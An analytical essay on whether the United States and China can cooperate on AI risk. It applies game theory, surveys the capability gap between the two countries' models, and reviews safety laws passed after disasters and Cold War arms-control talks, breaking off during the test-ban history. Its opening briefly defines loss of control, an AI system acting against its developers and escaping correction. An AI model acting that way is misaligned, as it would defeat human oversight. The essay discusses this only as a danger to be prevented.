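# Cooperation between the United States and China on AI risk, and why it may come only after a catastrophe

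## The two claims and the games used to argue about them

Cooperation between the United States and China on AI risk means any arrangement, from a shared safety test to a treaty, in which the two leading AI powers limit work that could endanger both. The most discussed danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. Most of the worry is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

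Two claims recur in the debate. One is that the United States and China could restrain themselves out of self-interest, without friendship or a world authority to enforce the rules. The other is that governments act on a technology's dangers only after a disaster.

The common objection to the claim about self-interest is that a country that stops alone falls behind, so each keeps going even if both would be better off stopping. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reply that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest if its leaders judge the cost of losing control to be high enough. The result depends on the cost leaders perceive, which may differ from the true cost. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) made a similar point about armaments in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observing that decision makers act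 on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues are not neutral, since two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but anyone can check their mathematics.

That condition joins the two claims. If leaders hold back only when they believe in the danger, and believe in it only after seeing the technology do harm, then Washington and Beijing can reach agreement only after a catastrophe. Either step could fail. Roussel and colleagues think that expert warnings and public worry have been raising the perceived cost since 2023, without any catastrophe. And an accident might persuade each government that its rival, rather than the technology, is dangerous.

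### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. A game consists of the players, the options open to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome: a number for how much that player values the outcome, all things considered. In the AI case the players are usually the two states, and each has two options. It can race, which means developing advanced AI as fast as possible, or pause, which means holding back for safety. That makes four outcomes, and game theorists label one side's payoffs in them with four letters:

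- T, the temptation payoff: this side races while the other pauses.
- R, the reward: both pause.
- P, the punishment: both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff: this side pauses while the other races.

The simplification is drastic, because governments can slow down by degrees and a state is not a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues concede that a US administration, with an election every four years, may make short-term choices that work against the country's long-term interest. But the simplification gives a clear test of which outcomes can last.

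An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would prefer the other shop. So an equilibrium need not be what everyone wants, and when a game has two, the players could end up at either.

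### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma the order of payoffs is T > R > P > S, and the table below uses 4, 3, 2 and 1 for them. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both countries pause, each gets 3, but either could get 4 by racing alone, so a mutual pause is not stable. If the US races while China pauses, China gets 1 and could get 2 by racing as well. The same is true for the US if the roles are reversed. If both race, each gets 2, and a side that paused alone would drop to 1. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, although both sides would prefer the 3 from a mutual pause.

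Trust alone does not produce cooperation in this game. Even an American president who was certain that China would pause would do better by racing, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. An agreement would need an outside penalty for cheating large enough to make racing worse than pausing.

### The stag hunt

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit, and then the others get nothing. The payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S, so the only change from the table above is that the 3 and the 4 have swapped places.

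| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both countries pause, each gets 4, and either would drop to 3 by switching to racing, so mutual pausing is an equilibrium. If both race, each gets 2, and either would drop to 1 by pausing alone, so mutual racing is also an equilibrium. The other two outcomes are not equilibria. If the US races while China pauses, for example, the US could go from 3 to 4 by pausing, and China could go from 1 to 2 by racing.

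In the stag hunt, a side races only out of fear. In the prisoner's dilemma, as Jervis points out, it also has an offensive motive, the hope of taking advantage of the other. Fear alone can still break up the hunt. A hunter may suspect that another has misunderstood the situation or cannot resist a rabbit, and voicing the suspicion makes the others more likely to leave.

How much confidence a side needs depends on the sizes of the payoffs, so the numbers here must represent amounts as well as ranks. If q is the probability the US assigns to China pausing, then pausing is worth 4q + 1(1 − q) to the US on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Pausing is better when q is above one half. If falling behind would be a calamity, so that S is −5 instead of 1, q must be above seven eighths. Both sides still like the mutual pause best, but an 80 per cent chance that the other will keep to it is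 no longer enough.

Jervis regards this fear of exploitation as the strongest force behind arms competition. His example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about S, the payoff for holding back while the other side arms. Opponents of a crash programme thought the US was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the weapon first.

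Some arguments for racing leave out R. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 by W. G. Nicholson about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson weighed the cases where only Britain built, only Russia built and both built, and recommended building without mentioning the case where neither did. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, also left out mutual restraint in its reply to the Future of Life Institute's call. In a passage that Roussel and colleagues quote, it warned that a pause by the US alone would hand China "an enormous advantage". This comparison of S with P may well be correct, but it doesn't address the argument for a pause by both countries.

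### Three other games, and what moves a state between them

Chicken, deadlock and harmony also appear in writing about the AI race.

- In chicken the order is T > R > S > P: mutual racing is the worst outcome of all, so each side wants to race only if it expects the other to give way.
- In deadlock the order is T > P > R > S: both sides prefer racing together to pausing together, and they have nothing to negotiate.
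- In harmony R is above T and S is above P, so each side does best by pausing whatever the other does.

Belief in the danger can turn one of these games into another. Suppose American leaders start with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, then become convinced that a system built in haste, even by an unopposed United States, might escape control and ruin everyone. That lowers the value of T for them. If T falls below R, and Chinese leaders come to the same view, the two countries are in a stag hunt. If both also come to see a race between two hurried rivals as worse than letting the other side go ahead alone, P falls below S and the game becomes harmony. Researchers use models of the AI race to estimate how much danger each of these changes requires.

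According to Jervis, cooperation becomes more likely when R or S rises, when T or P falls, or when each side more strongly expects the other to cooperate. A frightening accident would mainly lower T and P. By itself, it would do little to make either side expect the other to cooperate, and in a stag hunt both sides race if neither expects the other to pause. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, gives each side more reason to expect cooperation. It can also raise S, since a state that discovers cheating early loses less from it.

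Repeating the game also makes cooperation easier. If the two sides play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, and each responds to a single betrayal by racing in every later round, a side that cheats gains 1 point once (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 point in each later round (2 instead of 3). Mutual pausing can then be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is always at least one half. A race that ends with one side permanently ahead has no further rounds, so it matters whether AI development is one contest or many.

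### The security dilemma

Even two states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race, because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Bars on a house's windows threaten nobody, but Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. German leaders had reason to worry about it whatever the British intended. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a threat.

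Good intentions today are not enough, because leaders cannot bind their successors. Jervis argues that the security dilemma is less severe when defence has the advantage over attack, and when a state can arm for defence in a way that looks different from preparing to attack. AI seems unlikely to meet the second condition, because a large data centre looks much the same from outside whether its owner plans to use it for medical research, for defending networks or for breaking into them.

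### Who is racing, and how far apart they are

Companies build the AI systems. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American firms at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) against a changing group of dozens in China, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax. Most models of the race nonetheless have only two players, the American and Chinese states. Roussel and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that very few places have the computing power and the talent. Even between the two countries, computing power is unequal. The United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity delivered since 2022, and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

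Advanced AI could bring new medicines, scientific discoveries and higher productivity, and rivals could share some of these benefits. They race because whoever builds superintelligence first could gain a military and political lead that the other could not recover from. Game theorists call the gap between coming first and coming second the first-mover advantage. The incentive to race depends heavily on the size of this advantage, which the racers may overestimate. Chinese companies are also pursuing superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to it with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. Both countries kept racing towards more powerful models while voicing worries about the risks, as the Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

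American AI companies are months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

Estimates of the gap in late 2026 depend on how it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best proprietary ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the leading downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot made the model downloadable a month before, and by this method it grows every day until the next release.

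Another Artificial Analysis index shows a wider gap. On 8 December American models filled its top ten, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 4 points in January, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model carries out by itself. The new version doesn't explain all of the increase, because in little more than a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

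The gap is about half a year in hacking, the ability with the most direct military use. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, put the best downloadable model six to seven months behind the top closed ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well against three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 of June 2026.

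China's best public models seem to have been three to seven months behind American models at the end of 2026, with signs that the gap was widening. With a lead that short, the United States could not slow down much on its own without losing it. Unreleased models are harder to judge because, as Raschka notes, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

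## Safety laws written after disasters, 1912 to 1990

Much of the evidence that governments act only after a disaster comes from the history of safety law. The law article *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990: Legislation in the Wake of a Crisis* traces the US law on toxic waste sites to the contamination at Love Canal, a law on chemical emergencies to the gas leak at Bhopal, and the law on oil spills to the wreck of the *Exxon Valdez*. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, collects similar cases with AI in mind.

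In five well-known cases between 1912 and 1990, officials or campaigners wanted to change the rules before the accident, and in four of them a written proposal already existed. Short accounts like these usually leave out that earlier history.

### The *Titanic* and the first Safety of Life at Sea convention

British officials had known since 1886 that emigrant ships carried too few lifeboats. That year, three senior officers of the Board of Trade, the ministry that regulated shipping, calculated that a liner with 1,200 people aboard was required to carry boats for only 216. They wanted enough boats and rafts for everyone. A House of Commons committee largely agreed in 1887, according to *Board of Trade's Administration*, a chapter of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry report on the sinking of the Titanic.

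The British Parliament passed an Act in 1888, and in 1894 the Board of Trade issued a table that set the minimum number of boats by a ship's tonnage. The top row was for ships of "10,000 and upwards", which seemed enough when the largest emigrant steamer measured 12,952 tons. The *Titanic* measured 46,328 tons. The rules required it to have boat and raft space for 962 people. It had space for 1,178, and 2,201 were aboard.

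Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry why he had left the table unchanged. He thought Atlantic steamers were the safest way to travel in the world, and that a ministry should not impose rules on them while their record was clean. He said ships were getting stronger, agreed routes helped them avoid ice, and wireless had come into use. He also argued that more boats would crowd the decks and need extra crew with nothing else to do, and that shipowners were already exceeding the legal minimum. Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, found this explanation strong but decided that it did not justify the delay.

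By 1911 the rules were being revised. In February the minister responsible told an MP that they dated from 1894 and that he would refer them to an advisory committee, according to Hansard (1911), the record of British parliamentary debates. The Board's principal ship surveyor drew up a scale that would have given the *Titanic* boats for everyone aboard on its only voyage, though he would have allowed fewer on a ship with good watertight compartments. The advisory committee asked for much less in its proposal of July 1911. The inquiry calculated, in its chapter on the *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*, that under this proposal a ship of that size with watertight compartments and wireless would have needed lifeboat space for only 830 people, which was less than the *Titanic* already had.

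The Board's reply asking the committee for a more thorough revision is dated 16 April 1912, the day after the ship sank. Mersey was satisfied that officials had begun preparing it some days earlier.

More than 800 passengers and 688 crew died when the Titanic sank in April 1912, according to HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea*. Within five months, the Board of Trade had issued new rules requiring lifeboats for everyone on board, a newspaper reported that September in *Life-Saving at Sea*. A surveyor told the inquiry into the sinking that he no longer thought watertight compartments should exempt a ship from carrying lifeboats.

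Delegates from 13 countries met in London in November 1913 and signed the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea on 20 January 1914, 21 months after the Titanic sank. It required lifeboats for everyone, continuous radio watches on larger ships and an international ice patrol, according to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*. Then the First World War began, and only five of the 13 countries ratified the convention. It never came into force, but governments carried parts of it into a new convention in 1929, according to *History of life-saving appliances requirements* from the UN's International Maritime Organization.

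Mersey doubted that an earlier revision would have saved anyone, because he did not expect that the Board would have required enough extra boats, in a passage reprinted by the Library of Congress (2012). The committee's figure of 830 supports his view. The idea of boats for everyone aboard was 26 years old by April 1912, but the proposal then closest to becoming law was far weaker.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the drug law of 1938

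In 1937 the main American law on medicines, the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, did not require companies to test whether a product was poisonous before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had put together an exhibition of harmful but legal products, which a reporter called the American Chamber of Horrors. A bill to replace the old law spent five years in Congress, according to the FDA's history of the 1938 Act. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that by 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments over the bill, but Congress still had not acted.

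In 1937 a company in Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that was saving people with streptococcal infections. The company dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison chemically related to antifreeze, and released 240 gallons without testing whether it was toxic, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018).

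The medicine killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), and many were children. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, explains that the company had broken the law only by calling the medicine an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing alcohol.

President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, less than a year after the deaths. The act required companies to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug and give evidence that it was safe. Most of the bill was ready before the deaths, but public anger got it through Congress and led legislators to rewrite its drug provisions to prevent another such poisoning.

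Another version of the FDA's history adds that Congress had passed health bills only after a medical disaster before, and would do so again.

### Thalidomide and the drug amendments of 1962

The next major change to American drug law began as an inquiry into prices. In 1958 the Federal Trade Commission published a study of how companies made and priced antibiotics. According to *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019), the study's topics, including patents, marketing and sales, were similar to those Senator Estes Kefauver soon took up.

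Senator Estes Kefauver chaired the Senate's subcommittee on monopolies and opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. According to the FDA's historian John Swann, Kefauver believed that patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising misled them. He introduced a bill on truth in drug labelling and marketing. The 1938 drug law had other weaknesses. A company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, and the FDA could not enforce standards in factories.

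Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Most of this harm happened outside the United States. The FDA had not approved the drug, although about 20,000 American patients took it in an unregulated trial. *Part III*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, describes the American disaster as "narrowly averted".

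Thalidomide birth defects in Europe drew public attention to the pending bill, and Congress passed it unanimously, according to the FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments*. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962, less than a year after doctors had linked the drug to the defects. Congress was responding to a disaster that had mainly harmed people in other countries and that Americans had narrowly escaped.

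The new law covered much more than the accident. Companies now had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug, whereas before they could sell it if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The old rule could have let thalidomide onto the market. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked, which would not have stopped thalidomide because it was an effective sedative.

The FDA also took over the regulation of prescription drug advertising, one of Kefauver's original concerns. Only one of the main changes in a list published by the FDA directly addresses his other concern, prices. It introduced controls to stop companies from selling generic drugs as expensive medicines under new names.

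### The Grand Canyon collision and the Federal Aviation Act of 1958

Air traffic in the United States had outgrown the system for controlling it by the mid-1950s. The Civil Aeronautics Administration was chronically short of money and large parts of the country had no radar cover, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. In uncontrolled airspace, pilots were solely responsible for avoiding other aircraft, according to CBS News. Several study groups had looked at the problem, and in February 1956 President Eisenhower appointed Edward P. Curtis to plan a better system.

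On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. In *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the accident a major factor in the creation of its predecessor. But the new agency was not created quickly. In 1957 Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency by 1959, and Eisenhower signed a more limited law to modernise the airways.

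In the spring of 1958, military aircraft collided with civil ones twice within about a month. Eisenhower asked Congress for the agency on 13 June, as the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* describes. He signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, ten weeks after his request and almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision.

The effect of the accidents is harder to judge in this case. *Air Law*, a contemporary comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, held that it took several tragedies "to awaken Congress". The FAA's official history also mentions the coming of jet airliners, which would have strained the old system even without a collision. Congress acted only slightly ahead of Curtis's timetable. The collisions may have led Congress to create the agency a few months sooner, or Congress might have ignored his report without them.

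The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 put one agency in charge of the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared. This addressed that year's collisions between civil and military aircraft more directly than the 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, in which both aircraft were civil.

### The *Exxon Valdez* and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990

People warned about oil tankers in Prince William Sound, on the coast of Alaska, before the tankers began sailing there. In 1972 the US interior secretary told Congress that new American ships on the route would have double bottoms, so that a tanker could scrape a rock without losing its cargo. When the Alaska pipeline neared completion in 1977, only a few of the ships had them. State officials and environmentalists thought an accident was inevitable, while a spokesman for the pipeline company called it "a one-in-a-million chance", according to the Los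 Angeles Times' *Grounding of Tanker Caps Lengthy Debate Over Risks*.

Tankers then made more than 8,700 safe trips through the sound, and the industry and the Coast Guard grew complacent, as the Alaska Oil Spill Commission's *The Wreck of the Exxon Valdez* (1990) describes. Studies for the commission later estimated that a catastrophic spill would happen about once in 11,600 trips. At that rate, tankers had nearly an even chance of completing 8,700 trips without one. The clean record was therefore weak evidence of safety, the same kind that Chalmers had relied on for the Atlantic liners.

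Congress had also been working on an oil spill law for 14 years. The bills would have made the industry pay to clean up spills and compensate victims. The House passed one in five Congresses, but none became law, chiefly because the House and Senate could not agree on whether federal law should override state law. Jones, who chaired the House committee responsible, recounts this history in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989).

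Some spills in those years were far larger than the one in Alaska. The tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled 68 million gallons of oil off France in 1978, and a Mexican well leaked at least 125 million in 1979 and 1980. Neither spill led Congress to pass the comprehensive law. In 1980 legislators even dropped the oil provisions from a toxic waste bill to get the rest passed.

A separate campaign for double bottoms failed for 15 years. The United States proposed them at an international conference in 1978, but only France supported the proposal. Congress was then reluctant to require them on American ships when foreign competitors faced no such requirement, according to The Seattle Times' *Battle in Congress* (1989).

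Jones introduced the latest oil spill bill on 16 March 1989. Eight days later the *Exxon Valdez* hit Bligh Reef and spilled 10.8 million gallons of crude oil, which fouled more than 1,000 miles of coastline. The wreck killed nobody, but the Alaska Oil Spill Commission's final report linked four deaths to the cleanup. The spill ranked only 34th by volume among the world's oil spills of the previous 25 years. Americans reacted strongly, in part because they thought of Alaska as an unspoiled wilderness.

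Even then, an amendment requiring double hulls on new tankers lost in the Senate that August, by 51 votes to 48. The House passed its version of the bill in November by 375 to 5, but negotiations between the two chambers continued into 1990. In June of that year, Crow (1990) reported in *Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* that little had happened and that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push lawmakers to act. The Senate passed the final bill by 99 to 0 and the House by 360 to 0, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from NOAA, the US ocean agency. President Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, nearly 17 months after the spill.

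The law created a one-billion-dollar fund for cleanup and damages and let states set stricter rules, which settled the old dispute in their favour. Many of its other provisions closely matched the details of the accident. The contents list of the US Congress's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (1990) includes double hulls, checks on alcohol and drug abuse among ships' officers, and a light for Bligh Reef. According to testimony, the captain had been drinking ashore that day. A Coast Guard study estimated that a double hull would have prevented up to 60 per cent of the spill.

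### What the cases have in common

| Disaster | Harm | What was already under way | Rule that followed | Time from disaster to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, April 1912 | About 1,500 deaths | Draft lifeboat rules of July 1911 | Safety of Life at Sea convention, signed January 1914 | 21 months |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 deaths | Bill to replace the drug law of 1906 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | Less than a year |
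| Thalidomide, harm recognised in late 1961 | More than 10,000 birth defects, mostly outside the US | Kefauver's bill, from hearings that began in 1959 | Drug Amendments, October 1962 | Less than a year |
| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | 128 deaths | Curtis's study, begun in February 1956 | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | 26 months |
| *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | 10.8 million gallons of oil spilled | Oil spill bills, since 1975 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months |

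After a disaster, legislatures tend to pass laws that somebody has already drafted, because they need a text to act quickly. A draft was available in four of the five cases. But governments adopted lifeboats for everyone on board, stricter drug provisions and double hulls, each of which went further than the proposal closest to passing before the disaster. Supporters of a strong rule can therefore get a stricter law after a disaster, as well as an earlier one.

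It is less certain how far the disasters caused the laws. The oil case is the best evidence that a disaster was needed, because similar bills had failed for 14 years before one passed without a single vote against it. *In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez*, a legal analysis, describes a comprehensive law as "an unlikely development" before the wreck. Ballentine claims only that the deaths "hastened" the drug law of 1938.

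A single disaster was not always enough to produce a law. Air safety reform began after the Grand Canyon collision but was completed only after more collisions in 1958, and NOAA's *It Took More Than the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (2015) credits later spills with helping to pass the Act of 1990. Because all five cases ended in a law, they cannot show how often a disaster changes nothing, or how often governments act without a disaster.

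The new rules mostly addressed the kind of accident that had just happened. This makes sense when a similar accident could happen again, as when a tanker hits a reef. It helps less with a technology that changes quickly, because the next failure may look different. The 1962 amendments were the broadest of the five laws, perhaps because Kefauver had been investigating the whole drug industry before Congress learned of thalidomide's effects.

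For the United States and China, the most important difference among these measures is whether they were national or international. Four of the five were American laws, which one country could pass and enforce. The *Titanic* convention needed the consent of many governments, and it failed to come into force even though none of them had much to gain from unsafe ships. The double-bottom proposal of 1978 failed because most shipping nations opposed it and the United States would not impose the rule on its own ships alone. In 1990 Congress avoided this problem by applying the double-hull rule to foreign tankers in American waters as well. Neither the United States nor China has similar power over AI systems that the other develops at home.

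## What it took for nuclear rivals to agree, 1946 to 1994

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each prepared for war with the other, and no higher authority could punish either for cheating. They still made several agreements on nuclear and biological dangers, which are the closest precedents for a US-China agreement on AI. Some attempts at agreement followed a disaster, some followed a near miss, and two treaties were made without either.

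| Proposal or agreement | What came first | Result | How states could check on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Disaster: Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | No agreement | International ownership and inspection |
| Hotline, June 1963 | Near miss: Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Agreement after 8 months | Nothing to check |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Accident: Bravo test, 1954. Near miss: Cuban Missile Crisis | Agreement 9 years after Bravo | Each side's own instruments |
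| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Neither | Agreement | Tracking from the ground, visits to bases on the Moon |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Neither | Agreement, which the Soviet Union secretly broke | No inspections |
| Conventions on nuclear accidents, September 1986 | Disaster: Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two agreements after 5 months | Radiation monitors in other countries |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Disaster: Chernobyl | Agreement after 8 years | National reports that other states review |

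### The Baruch Plan

American atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but this catastrophe was not enough to make the United States and the Soviet Union agree to control atomic energy soon afterwards. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that the bomb did make officials take seriously ideas they would normally have dismissed as naive. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls.

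The American plan began as a report by a State Department committee, which relied heavily on the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee did not believe inspectors alone could stop a country from turning civil nuclear plants to military use. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the system broke down.

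The financier Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. The main terms in his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), were these:

- An international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest.
- States would face fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants.
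- No permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.
- The system would start in stages, with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium among the earliest tasks.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. States would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, which at the time meant American bombs only. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

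Both plans called for eliminating atomic weapons, but they differed on the order of steps. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union wanted a ban before controls, while the United States refused to give up its bombs until controls were in place.

The American and Soviet plans each left the other side exposed. Under the American plan, foreign surveyors would enter the Soviet Union near the start, while the United States would hand over its know-how first, then its plants and nuclear materials, and its finished weapons last. Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation at the time, wrote in *A forerunner of the NPT* that this could have taken years. If Washington had pulled out halfway, it would have kept its bombs and learned where Soviet uranium was. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union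 had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that his own government was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without inspectors to check whether Moscow was building a bomb.

Both fears were reasonable. The United States was sending its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union relied on secrecy to protect its factories from atomic attack, and inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets to American bombers. Some Americans and Britons did want to use force while only the United States had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe list several generals and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who called on the United States to threaten war. In game theory terms,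 S, the payoff for holding back while the other side does not, was so low for both that even a strong shared interest in R, the payoff when both hold back, could not outweigh it.

The commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

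Historians and participants disagree about whether the United States and the Soviet Union missed a chance to agree. Goldschmidt points out that Moscow shifted its position in June 1947, when Gromyko proposed an international commission with its own inspectors and a right of access to mines and plants, much like the arrangement in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen by mid-1948, too few to hide many of them. Goldschmidt believes that a treaty along the lines of Gromyko's proposal, if every state had joined, could probably have slowed or even prevented the arms race.

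The Soviet archives support a gloomier view. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding inspections to the Soviet proposal because the Americans were attacking it for having none. Stalin agreed within two days. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. American officials had lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, who think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan.

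The gloomier view has better evidence, but Goldschmidt's point about numbers still matters. Disarmament was easiest to check at the start, when there was little to hide, but by 1959 the two arsenals held more than 10,000 weapons. The later agreements required much less. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post written with AI in mind, suggests that limited, targeted rules may be far more feasible than a single world monopoly over a dangerous technology.

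### Fallout and the first test-ban talks

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout made people ill on Rongelap, 110 miles away, and US authorities evacuated 236 islanders. The fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area. One of them died that September, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

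Protests followed around the world, and the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium, arguing that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement. President Eisenhower was more interested. He told his advisers in May 1954 that a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot", but he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests.

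The tests continued for four more years. The three nuclear powers carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The health damage was slow and hard to see. A US government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

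Bravo made testing a political issue, but the first real negotiations began only after the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect a secret test. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other nuclear powers did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all hurried through a last round of tests beforehand.

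The talks stalled over underground tests, which look much like earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, and Eisenhower also hoped that inspections would open up Soviet society. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that Moscow had accepted inspections in principle in June 1957 but would not say how many it would allow. Then new American data suggested that the Geneva scientists had overestimated how well they could tell bombs from earthquakes. The data were misleading, but they strengthened the opponents of a ban.

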